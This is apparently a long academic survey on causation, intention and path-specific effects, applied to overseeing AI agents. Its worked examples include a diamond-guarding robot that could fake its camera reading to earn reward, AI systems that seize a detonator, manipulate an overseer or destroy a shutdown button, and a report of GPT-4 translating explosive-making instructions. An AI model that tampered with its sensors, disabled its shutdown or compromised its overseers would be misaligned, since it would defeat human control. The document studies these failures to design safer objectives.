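Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed that an intentional action must follow the agent's plan. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet, and his plan did not include the pigs, so on this view he did not kill intentionally. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that a new accident can be found for any plan. Suppose the plan is to shoot the victim in the chest. The bullet hits the chest, but the victim is wearing a bullet-proof vest, falls backwards onto a knife and dies. The plan could specify that the bullet itself must kill the victim, but then another accident would fit that description, and plans soon become more detailed than anyone's real intentions. Keil notes the opposite difficulty, that almost everything people do departs slightly from what they planned, usually without any deviance.

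Even when events follow an agent's plan exactly, the outcome may not be the agent's doing. In another of Di Nucci's cases, Ian shoots at Jen and the bullet takes exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero caught it halfway and steered it. Di Nucci concludes that the superhero, not Ian, killed Jen.

Other philosophers require the movement to be sensitive to the content of the intention. The climber fails this test, because his hands would not have worked harder to let go if the rope had been sticky. Markus Schlosser argues that nervousness has no content, so a movement it causes is not a response to what the climber wanted. Torbjörn Tännsjö objects that an ordinary kick of a ball includes many small leg movements that are not responses to the wish to kick. The objection seems answerable, since a kick can be intentional even if some parts of it are not.

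A change to the superhero story makes it a harder test. Suppose the superhero would have steered the bullet to whatever target Ian chose. The result is now fully sensitive to Ian's intention, but the superhero still does the steering. If a guidance chip in the bullet did the same job, most people would say that Ian killed Jen. The superhero seems to disqualify the route because he is another agent with a choice of his own, and sensitivity doesn't capture that.

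Harry Frankfurt looked instead at what happens while the agent is acting. On his account, a movement is an action if the agent guides it, which means being ready and able to correct it. A driver coasting downhill may touch nothing because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding it, since he would steer or brake if necessary. The climber can't correct anything once his hands give way.

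Di Nucci favours this approach. It works well for bodily movements but has trouble with their later effects, because people intentionally shoot and write to each other even though nobody can correct a bullet in flight or a letter in the post. Di Nucci considers a gunman who uses the stampede as his weapon. He apparently kills on purpose, though he has no control over the pigs. The reply is that people do not intend what they think unlikely, just as a beginner who hits a hole-in-one does not do so intentionally. That covers cases where success seems unlikely, but a gunman who knew the herd well might have good reason to be confident.

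The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no solution is generally accepted, though Shepherd, in *The Shape of Agency* (2021), still defends a causal account based on control. Keil agrees with Davidson that it is hopeless to spell out what causing an action "in the right way" means. Some causal theorists had wanted to leave that job to neuroscience, but Keil argues that no natural process is deviant in itself. The climber's nerves and muscles worked normally, and his case is deviant only by comparison with what someone wanted or expected, just as a medicine's side effects are the effects nobody wanted. If Keil is right, an overseer could know every detail of a causal process and still need to decide which departures matter.

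### Accurate hallucinations and faked cameras

That decision is easier for observation, because an observer's purpose is to find out how things are. H. P. Grice's causal theory of perception (1961) holds that seeing a thing requires that the thing cause the experience in the right way. *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (Lewis, 1980) starts from a simple version of the theory, in which a person sees if the scene before their eyes causes a visual experience that matches it.

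In one of Lewis's counterexamples, a blind man has a light meter on his head. Whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough, the meter switches on electrodes in his brain that give him an experience of a landscape, always the same one. On a bright day, he happens to be facing just such a landscape. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but the man does not see the scene. Lewis calls this a veridical (truthful) hallucination.

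Grice excluded such cases by requiring the standard process, which in people runs from light through the eye and the optic nerve to the brain. Lewis objects that this would also exclude a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain, even though a blind person with a good one would see. We could widen "standard" to include it, but only because we already know that it lets people see. Requiring reliability over time doesn't work either, because a prosthetic eye with a loose wire might let its owner see for a single moment, and a run of lucky hallucinations could go on for years without the person seeing.

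What matters, Lewis argues, is what the person would have experienced if the scene had been different. There must be a large class of alternative scenes, divided into many groups, such that:

1. any scene in the class would cause an experience that closely matches it, and
2. scenes from different groups would cause different experiences.

The second condition is needed because matching can be too easy. In total darkness, every scene produces an accurate experience of darkness, and nobody can tell one scene from another. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, so some cases will be borderline.

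The diamond example has only two scenes and two readings, so Lewis's test reduces to two potential responses: the reading must be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it is gone.

| Arrangement | Reading if the diamond is there | Reading if it is gone | Lewis's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest camera | 1 | 0 | passes |
| Photograph taped over the lens | 1 | 1 | fails |
| Scale under the diamond, with a computer that draws the picture | 1 | 0 | passes |
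| Honest camera, plus a robot that would tape up the photograph if the diamond went | 1 | 1 | fails |

On nights when the diamond survives, the photograph is accurate, but it fails Lewis's test because it would have shown a diamond whatever had happened. A recording that plays whenever the room is bright enough fails for the same reason, although in that case the scene helps cause the reading.

The scale and computer are the owner's equivalent of a prosthetic eye. They share almost nothing with the old camera, and an owner who insisted on the original process would have to reject them. Lewis's test accepts them because it asks only for the right sensor relation, whatever mechanism produces it. (A lump of lead would fool the scale, just as a glass copy would fool the camera, so each passes only for a certain range of scenes.)

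Lewis adds that the dependence must run from the scene to the experience. If a computer predicted a man's random hallucinations a few seconds ahead and lit up a screen in front of him to match, his experience would always fit the screen, but he wouldn't be seeing it. A robot could likewise keep the camera's reading accurate by setting the reading first and then removing or returning the diamond to match. The owner could detect this by moving the diamond independently.

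The last row of the table is a version of a case Lewis found hard. A man's eyes work normally, but a censor stands by, ready to keep his experience the same if the scene changes. The scene doesn't change, and the censor does nothing. Lewis decided that the man does not see, because he can't tell one scene from another.

Writing as Le Catt (1982), Lewis rejects that verdict in *Censored Vision*. The man's experience depends on the signal partway along his optic nerve, and that signal depends on the scene, even though the experience does not depend on the scene overall. Lewis calls this stepwise dependence and counts it as seeing. If the censor were part of the visual mechanism itself, neither intuition nor the corrected test would give a clear answer.

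Le Catt may well be right about the word "see", but an owner with a robot standing by to tape up the photograph wants to know whether the diamond is there. Tonight's reading did come through the lens from a real diamond, so a check on how it was produced would pass. But the reading would have been 1 with or without the diamond, so it gives the owner no evidence that the diamond is there. Lewis's original test is better for that purpose. It is also harder to apply, because it depends on what the reading would have been if the diamond had been missing.

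### Means and side effects

Actions also have effects that are no part of what the agent was after. Moral philosophers have long asked whether harm of this kind is easier to justify than harm the agent uses as a means. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it sometimes is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version with four conditions:

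1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
4. There is a reason serious enough to justify allowing the bad effect.

The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect compares two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other attacks a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second.

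Not intending a harm doesn't by itself excuse it. A doctor can't treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine and then plead that they intended only to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer argues that people who foresee harm must also try to reduce it, even at some risk or loss to themselves.

Critics have mostly attacked the distinction between means and side effects. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney describes the worry that an apparently intended harm may turn out to be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen harm very close to it. The first pilot could say that he only needs the civilians to seem dead until the enemy surrenders. People may also not apply the distinction neutrally. Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more likely to call an effect intentional if they disapprove of it.

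### A formal definition of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, draw the line with a causal model. As with Bob's garage fire, the idea is that people intend an effect if they would have had no reason to act had it been coming anyway. Let U be the agent's utility, a the action taken and REF(a) a set of alternatives to compare it with. The agent intends to affect the variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O meets two conditions:

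- E[U under a] ≤ E[U under a′, with O′ set to the values it would have under a], for the best a′ in REF(a)
- no smaller part of O′ is enough to make this true.

The expectations use the agent's own beliefs. O′ can be larger than O because people sometimes act for several reasons at once, and removing just one of them would not make the action pointless. The second condition excludes effects that merely accompany the real reason. To intend a particular outcome O = o, the agent must intend to affect O, must think o is possible, and must expect no other possible value of O to be better.

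In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Someone can either leave a lever alone or pull it to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. If each death has a utility of −1 and the act of pulling the lever has a utility of −0.1, then pulling it has a total utility of −1.1.

| What is guaranteed if the lever stays put | Utility of leaving it | At least −1.1? |
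|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | no |
| The five survive | 0 | yes |
| The one on the side track dies | −6 | no |
| Both | −1 | yes, but the five surviving was enough |

So the person who pulls the lever intends to save the five and does not intend to kill the one.

In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person there. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the person's death, the agent intends only the hit, but if one variable covers both, the agent intends the death. This is the closeness problem again, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on how one models the case.

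Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on the alternative the action is compared with. In one example, a man takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both effects if the alternative is having no job, but he intends only to impress her if the alternative is an equally well-paid job that his parents would have preferred.

Ward and colleagues found two faults in the part of the 2018 definition about particular outcomes. It can imply that agents intend outcomes they cannot influence, and it can miss the outcome they acted for. In their example, an app recommends videos and earns reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns even more. The definition implies that the app intends only the sleeping user's "watching", because that outcome earns the most reward, even though the app's recommendations cannot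 bring it about.

Their correction adds the circumstances in which the agent causes the outcome. If π is the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative and Y a set of variables, the condition becomes

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y set to its values under π in circumstances W],

where neither Y nor W can be any smaller. In the diamond example without the option to fake, guarding earns 0.7 and idling 0.5. If the diamond were guaranteed to survive on nights with a timid thief, idling would earn 0.8 and the robot would have no reason to guard. A guarantee for quiet nights would change nothing, since the diamond survives those anyway. The robot therefore intentionally saves the diamond on nights with a timid thief and on no others, which are also the only nights when guarding makes a difference.

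Ward and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals, in which one guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent's behaviour changes. Other researchers had trained an agent on the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the right. Getting the coin therefore didn't fully explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in various places did change course.

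The same test gave an odd result for the language model GPT-4, which translated French instructions for making an explosive but refused once the user claimed to already know how to make it. The extra sentence probably drew the model's attention to the subject of the text or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change other things, and here the test, taken literally, would show that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

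There is still no consensus on a formal definition of intention in AI, according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025). But *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the definition by Ward and colleagues to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone.

These definitions do little to solve the problem of deviant chains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's climber did not intend to let go because, by then, he had no other option. That is the right answer, but it assumes what the repairs were meant to explain, which is why the climber's nervousness takes away his choice when a decision to let go would not. On their definition, the gunman clearly intended his victim's death. But the definition covers only what he was aiming at when he acted, so it doesn't settle whether a death by wild pigs counts as his doing.

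### What remains open about unintended harm

A definition of intention separates intended harms from unintended ones, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid the unintended ones. If Bob cares nothing about his neighbour's car, he will destroy it to save himself the slightest trouble. The law is often stricter. Someone who blows up a plane for the insurance may be guilty of murder without wanting anyone to die, because the deaths were almost certain. Lawyers call this indirect intent, and Ward and colleagues deliberately leave it out.

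Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner handle such harm with a separate measure, the degree of blameworthiness. For an action a and an alternative a′, it is

max(0, P(harm under a) − P(harm under a′)) × [N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))] / N,

where c is the expected cost of an action to the agent and N is a number larger than any of those costs. The overall degree is the highest value for any alternative. Blame rises with the difference the action made to the chance of harm, and falls if avoiding the harm would have been expensive. The person who pulls the trolley lever gets the maximum of 1 for a death they did not intend, since leaving the lever alone would have prevented it at no extra cost.

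The measure can use probabilities other than the agent's own. A doctor who never read the warnings about a drug may sincerely think it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge that doctor by what he or she would have believed after reading them. To use the measure, an overseer has to name the harm in advance and estimate how likely it was under each alternative.

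## The effect of an action along chosen paths

The blameworthiness measure compares the chance of harm under two actions, whichever causal path leads to the harm. An overseer who wants to credit the robot for guarding the diamond, but not for altering the camera, has to divide the effect of a single action among its causal paths. The mathematics for this comes mostly from research on medical treatments and discrimination.

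### Total, direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself causes clots. A trial that compares women on and off the pill measures the combined effect of these two influences, which may partly cancel out. To learn how the pill itself affects clotting, one has to leave out the path through pregnancy.

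For the diamond, let a be the robot's action, b the baseline action of idling, and M the camera's setting. R(a, m) is the reward if the robot does a and the camera has setting m, and M_a is the setting that a would produce. Four standard effects are then:

| Effect on reward | Definition | Guard | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | E[R(a, M_a)] − E[R(b, M_b)] | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Controlled direct, m = honest | E[R(a, m)] − E[R(b, m)] | 0.2 | 0 |
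| Controlled direct, m = faked | E[R(a, m)] − E[R(b, m)] | −0.1 | 0 |
| Natural direct | E[R(a, M_b)] − E[R(b, M_b)] | 0.2 | 0 |
| Natural indirect | E[R(b, M_a)] − E[R(b, M_b)] | 0 | 0.5 |

"Direct" here means "not through M", so it includes the path through the diamond as well as the cost.

The controlled direct effect depends on the value at which we fix M. Guarding gains 0.2 with a genuine camera but loses 0.1 with a faked one, because the reading is then 1 anyway and only the penalty for guarding remains. The natural direct effect fixes M at the value it would have had under the baseline. Pearl's example is a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. If we fix the aspirin at one tablet, the drug helps. If we fix it at zero, as it would be without the drug, the drug does nothing, so it has no natural direct effect.

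Indirect effects have no controlled version, because holding other variables fixed can't remove the direct arrow from the action to the outcome. The natural version keeps the action at its baseline but sets M to the value it would have if the action were taken. In the faking example, the robot idles all night with a photograph over the lens.

Natural effects suit an overseer because they remove the action's influence on a variable and leave every other influence in place. Pearl gives the example of a manufacturer who eliminates a drug's side effect of headaches. Patients will still get headaches from other causes, so this differs from setting headaches to zero. Similarly, if a cleaner sometimes knocks the camera, the natural effect still accounts for those knocks and removes only the robot's influence on the camera.

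### Pearl's rule for any set of paths

Pearl then extended the idea to any selection of arrows. Let g be the chosen arrows. For each variable, split its parents (its direct causes) into pa(g), which reach it by an arrow in g, and the rest. Then replace the variable's equation f with

f_g(pa(g), u) = f(pa(g), rest_b, u),

where u is the noise and rest_b stands for the values the remaining parents would have had under the baseline action on the same occasion. The path-specific effect of a is

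E[R under a, with the equations f_g] − E[R under b].

Every variable keeps its usual equation, but the new action has an effect only along the chosen arrows. Inputs along all other arrows keep the values they would have had if the robot had idled.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) computes the effect of an action along chosen paths in two passes through the graph. The first pass draws the noise and computes every variable under the baseline action. The second pass uses the same noise with the new action, but takes first-pass values for any parent that is not on a chosen path. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) instead gives a rule that works backwards from the outcome.

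The next table shows the procedure for a night with a timid thief. Holding the camera setting fixed means choosing every arrow except A → C, and holding the reading fixed means choosing every arrow except O → R.

| | Idle (first pass) | Guard, setting held | Fake, setting held | Guard, reading held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Camera setting used for the reading | honest | honest | honest | honest |
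| Reading used for the reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 |

Averaged over the three kinds of night, the scores are:

| Action | Ordinary reward | Camera setting held | Reading held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guard | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Fake | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the camera setting held fixed, faking earns no more than idling, and guarding earns the most. The scores also match the owner's intended value for all three actions, although the calculation doesn't refer to what the owner wants. With the reading held fixed, saving the diamond no longer raises the reward, so guarding leaves the robot 0.1 worse off. An overseer should therefore hold the sensor relation (here, the camera setting) fixed and let the reading vary.

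Holding the camera at its idle setting works only if that baseline is sound. If someone had already taped a photograph over the lens on idle nights, this method would give idling 1.0, guarding 0.9 and faking 1.0.

### Why the parts need not add up

Suppose the robot can guard and fake on the same night. Its reward is then 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, which is 0.4 more than idling. But if we let the action affect the reward through one path at a time and keep the others at baseline, the path through the diamond contributes 0.3, the path through the camera 0.5 and the cost −0.1, for a total of 0.7 rather than 0.4.

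The discrepancy comes from the nights with a timid thief, which have a probability of 0.3. On those nights, either guarding or the photograph alone would raise the reading from 0 to 1, so adding their separate contributions counts the same improvement twice.

Opening the paths one after another and leaving each open makes the parts add up, but each path's credit then depends on the order. If the diamond's path is opened first, it gets 0.3 and the camera's path gets the remaining 0.2. If the camera's path is opened first, it gets 0.5 and the diamond's path gets nothing.

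Pearl proved that the total effect of changing from b to a always equals the natural indirect effect of that change minus the natural direct effect of changing back. For guarding and faking together, the indirect effect through the camera is 0.5. Changing back to idling while the photograph stays up removes the loss from guarding, so the reverse direct effect is 0.1 and the total effect is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. In a linear model, the direct effect of changing back is the negative of the direct effect of changing forward, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

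An overseer might therefore go wrong by measuring the total effect and subtracting the part that came through the camera. For guarding and faking together, that gives 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the combination looks worse than idling. If the overseer instead holds the camera setting fixed, the combination comes out 0.2 above idling, the same as guarding alone, and the robot neither gains nor loses from the photograph.

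### Deciding which paths should count

The mathematics does not determine which paths to choose, and research on fairness shows how much can depend on that choice. Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling in which an American court asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". In Pearl's terms, the court was asking about a natural direct effect.

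*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) applies the idea to a system that screens CVs. An applicant's gender can influence the system's prediction directly, or through whether the applicant has a degree. Demographic parity requires the average prediction to be the same for men and women. Counterfactual fairness requires that each applicant would have received the same prediction had their gender been different, even if that would have changed whether they had a degree. Path-specific fairness applies this test only to paths somebody has labelled unfair. In the paper's diagram, the direct path is labelled unfair and the path through the degree is labelled fair.

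Two people can agree on the causal graph and all the numbers and still disagree about what is fair, because they label the paths differently. Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants have degrees. A firm hires 70% of men with a degree and 20% of men without one. For women, the rates are 60% and 10%. The firm therefore hires 50% of the men and 30% of the women. If women had degrees as often as men, it would hire 40% of them, so half of the 20-point gap runs through degrees. Someone who regards that path as fair will hold the firm responsible for only the other 10 points. Someone who thinks universities have been turning women away may count all 20.

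An overseer of an AI system has to make the same kind of judgement, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. In their model of a content recommender, they let the system benefit from building users' loyalty through good service but not from changing users' preferences, and some people would draw that line elsewhere. People could also disagree about the diamond's camera. A robot that wipes dust off the lens makes the readings more accurate, but because this effect goes through A → C, a score that holds the camera setting fixed gives the robot no credit for it.

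### The recanting witness

The calculations so far used the diamond's equations, which a real overseer would rarely have. Experiments can sometimes replace those equations. To score guarding with the camera held fixed, the owner could lock the camera and toss a coin each evening to decide whether the robot guards or idles.

Experiments are not always enough to find a path-specific effect. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe three layers of causal knowledge, which correspond to seeing, doing and imagining. A path-specific effect may require the third layer, because it combines what would happen under two different actions on the same occasion. Pearl showed that experiments are enough to find the effect of a single direct arrow from action to outcome if the noise terms are independent, but left open which other sets of paths have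 effects that experiments can identify.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, answered that question. A variable W, other than the action itself, is a recanting witness if:

1. a chosen path leads from the action to W,
2. a chosen path leads from W to the outcome, and
3. some other path from W to the outcome is not a chosen one.

If the graph contains a recanting witness, no collection of experiments can determine the effect in general. If it contains none and the noise terms are independent, experiments can determine it. (Farquhar and colleagues restate the criterion with a stray "no" that reverses it, though their example fits the original.) The name refers to a witness who changes their story, because W has to take the value it would have under the new action along one path and its baseline value along the other.

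The diamond graph has no recanting witness, but one more arrow can create one. Suppose that a thief who takes the diamond also smears the lens, and that a smeared camera detects a diamond only half the time, though it never shows one that isn't there. The graph now contains two routes from the diamond to the reading:

- D → O, which the owner wants to count
- D → C → O, which runs through the camera setting

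Ordinary rewards don't change, because the lens is smeared only when the diamond is gone. But suppose the owner still scores guarding with the camera as it would have been on an idle night. If a timid thief comes, guarding keeps the diamond on its pedestal, but the owner calculates the score with the lens smeared, as the thief would have left it on an idle night. To compute the score, the owner has to know what would have happened to the diamond with and without guarding.

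Let s be the share of nights on which the diamond would survive under both actions, which experiments can only narrow down to between 0.3 and 0.5. Guarding saves the diamond on 0.8 of nights, so its score is

s + 0.5 × (0.8 − s) − 0.1.

The result depends on what the owner assumes about the robot:

| Assumption about the robot | s | Score for guarding | Score for idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never loses a diamond that would have been safe if it had idled | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
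| Survival under guarding is independent of survival under idling | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| It saves every diamond that idling would lose, but attracts thieves on 0.2 of nights | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The owner could run every possible experiment and still not know whether guarding deserves a higher score than idling. Avin and colleagues prove their theorem with a similar pair of models. Both models give the same results in every experiment, but the path-specific probability that the outcome equals 0 is zero in one model and 1/6 in the other.

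In their medical example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without the drug. This question can't be answered because pneumonia is a recanting witness, meaning that it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

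Avin and colleagues also prove that every path-specific effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action. The owner of the diamond could therefore block A → C and leave D → C open. Guarding would then score 0.7 and faking 0.5, and experiments could determine both scores. But the robot would get credit for any change to the camera that it caused through the diamond, including the clean lens that results from keeping thieves away.

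### What simulation and assumptions add

A simulator avoids the problem because it can run the same night twice with the same random numbers. Yang and Bareinboim note in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that anyone who knows the full structural model can compute every counterfactual directly. Path-specific effects are therefore well defined for an agent that trains in simulation, which is the use Farquhar and colleagues have in mind. They need a simulator because their agents act many times. After the first step, the ordinary state of the world affects later rewards both directly and through the part they want to hold at baseline, so that state is a recanting witness.

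However, a simulator's answer may not hold in the real world. Two simulators could both reproduce every average in the owner's records and still score guarding differently, at 0.55 and 0.45, because their programmers linked the random numbers to the thieves in different ways. Comparing the simulators with experiments would not show which one was right.

Without a simulator, one can assume monotonicity, meaning that guarding never does harm on any individual night, as the first row of the table on guarding does. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes this as an assumption because no trial can measure how often a treatment harms someone who would have been fine without it. The owner might defend it from knowledge of how the robot works, for example if it guards silently and in the dark. Assuming independent noise terms is not enough, because s can be anywhere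 in its range even when the noise terms for the diamond, camera and reading are all independent of each other.

Another option is to change the experiment. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) divides a treatment into components that act along different paths, so that a future trial could set them separately. The owner might build a robot with one controller for dealing with thieves and another for handling the camera, then run the first as if the robot were guarding and the second as if it were idling. This approach stays closely tied to nested potential responses except where there is a recanting witness.

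### Recent results

Several recent papers try to avoid the problem of the recanting witness. For treatments repeated over time, *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) finds that a witness arises when two paths out of the same variable require conflicting values of the same treatment. If no variable has this conflict, a formula gives the effect along the chosen paths under further assumptions, including independent noise.

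In 2023, Iván Díaz proposed replacing the witness on one of the paths with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the same distribution. In the diamond example, the camera would get the lens from another randomly chosen idle night. Experiments can determine the resulting effect because it no longer depends on s. Changing from idling to guarding raises the average reading from 0.375 to 0.6, a gain of 0.225.

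The twin effect measures something slightly different from the natural effect along the same path. The natural effect on the reading is 0.15 if the robot never loses a diamond that was otherwise safe, and 0.05 if it attracts thieves on 20% of nights. After the cost of 0.1 is subtracted, both robots do better than idling by the twin effect, but only the first does by the natural effect.

In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how often such disagreements occur. They proved that the two kinds of effect are equal in linear outcome models where the witness and the mediator do not interact. The smeared lens breaks that condition because it matters only when the diamond is there. They then simulated varied models in which the path-specific effects could have opposite signs for different individuals. In the four scenarios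 with a continuous mediator, the two methods ranked the paths differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of settings. For the two paths that the substitution affects, the methods gave effects of opposite sign in 8.1% to 36.7% of settings. Ranking disagreements became more common as the correlation between the witness's values under the two treatments became more negative, and no experiment can measure that correlation. For yes-or-no outcomes, Le and colleagues show how to calculate limits on the gap between the two effects from data.

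The witness may also be hidden. In the smeared-lens example, the witness is the diamond, which the owner can't see. Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) show in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* that it is still possible to recover the effect that runs directly from the treatment to the mediator and on to the outcome, with the witness at its baseline. For the diamond, this is the reward that the robot gains by interfering with the camera directly. The owner could therefore measure the gain from tampering even when the gain from guarding can't be measured. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops related methods for graphs in which unmeasured causes influence several variables at once.

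Wu and colleagues replace the hidden witness with two proxy variables, which together must carry enough information about it. Apart from measured background factors, one of the proxies must depend on the treatment and the mediator only through the witness. A scale under the diamond could serve as that proxy, provided the robot can't put a lump of lead on it. They also assume that certain potential responses under different treatments are independent.

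## Objectives that ignore one channel

An overseer can use a path-specific effect to train an agent, not just measure the effect. If the agent earns reward only for what its actions achieve along permitted paths, it has nothing to gain from the other paths. The earliest proposal of this kind was to make an AI indifferent to whether anyone used its off switch, so that it would not interfere with the switch. That proposal did not use Pearl's mathematics.

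### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines people who don't fully understand what an AI wants. As a precaution, they surround it with explosives and give someone the detonator. This gives a capable AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. A large enough penalty for defecting would remove that reason, but nobody knows how to define defection. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off, while leaving its other goals unchanged.

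Let u be the AI's utility function, and let X be a chance event that sets off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and spares the AI if it comes out as 0. For a given history up to X, let U₁ and U₀ be the AI's expected utility after each result. The AI then maximises a corrected utility v, which equals u except in worlds where X = 1. There,

v = u − U₁ + U₀.

The correction subtracts what the AI expects after an explosion and adds what it would have expected without one. Suppose it expects a utility of 100 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. Under u, reducing the chance of an explosion from 0.9 to 0.1 is worth 80. Under v, both results are worth 100, so the reduction is worth nothing. Armstrong proves that, until X happens, an AI maximising v makes the same decisions whatever the probability that X = 1. If it decides to defect, it will probably leave the detonator alone, because that plan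 is simpler.

Armstrong would prefer X to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability stays constant. This also avoids having to divide zero by zero to work out the correction, which would happen if the AI became certain that X could not come out as 0. However, people could not sort all possible worlds by their history up to X, and leaving that to the AI is potentially dangerous. An AI that rewrites itself might also keep the correction but defeat its purpose, for example by placing more value on defecting in worlds where X never takes place.

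Indifference to the off switch also gives the AI no reason to protect the judgement of whoever operates it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) shows this with a model in which the overseer wants the AI to shut down half the time and, unless manipulated, asks for it in exactly those cases. The utility-indifferent AI obeys every instruction, but first it takes an action that raises its own reward and compromises the overseer's judgement. The overseer's average utility is −1/4, no better than if the AI had simply shut down. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives three conditions that together protect the overseer from harm: the AI must be obedient and cautious, and the overseer must be vigilant. In the 2023 model, indifference makes the AI obedient but doesn't keep the overseer vigilant.

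### A second copy of the agent

In 2016, Chris Olah proposed a more general rule, which Jessica Taylor helped to formalise in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The agent should choose its action A to maximise U(C), the utility of an outcome C, while ignoring any effect that passes through a second variable B. For example, if C is the agent's reward signal and B is the source code that computes it, the agent would work for reward but gain nothing by rewriting the code.

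The rule compares two probability distributions over actions, d and d′:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

In effect, a copy of the agent acts according to d, and its action determines B. The agent then acts according to d′, with B already settled, and receives the utility. A distribution d is optimal if choosing d′ = d maximises v_d(d′), so the copy and the agent must end up behaving alike.

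This makes the solution a fixed point, a distribution that is a best reply to itself. Often no single action qualifies, but some distribution always does if the agent has finitely many actions and can randomise. The score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts, so any mixture of best replies is also a best reply. Scores also change continuously with d, so if a sequence of distributions converges and their best replies do too, the limit of the replies is a best reply to the limit of the distributions. Given these two properties, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution, just as it guarantees Nash equilibria in games.

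In the simplest case, an agent outputs a bit, an opponent copies it, and the utility is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The real payoff is therefore always 0. An objective that ignores the copying treats the opponent's bit as independent of the agent's, but with the same probabilities. If the agent plans to output 1 with probability 0.7, the opponent's bit is also 1 with probability 0.7, so the best reply under this objective is always to output 0, which contradicts the plan. Only a fair coin flip is a best reply to itself. The objective gives it a score of 0.5 because two independent fair flips differ half the time.

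Taylor's example is a game with a shutdown button. The agent gets one point per paperclip if nobody presses the button and the points in the third column if someone does.

| Action | Utility if the button is unpressed | Utility if someone presses it | What really happens | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | unpressed | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | pressed | 5 |
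| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | people press it | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | unpressed | 9 |

An ordinary agent destroys the button. Under the rule, the only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The copy's button is then pressed half the time, so both of these actions score 5, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. The agent leaves the button alone, as its designers wanted, but its real utility is always 0, because it shuts down when nobody has asked it to and makes paperclips when that will lead people to press the button.

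Taylor also considers a ten-step version, in which people press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips. The agent gets a point for each paperclip if nobody presses the button, and for each step spent shut down if somebody does. The suggested solution, making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, scores 5. It is not a fixed point, because the agent can score 6 by making eight, looking at the button, and carrying on only if nobody has pressed it. Following that plan with probability 5/9 and otherwise shutting down at once is a fixed point. This policy scores about 5.6 under the rule, but its real utility is about 1.1.

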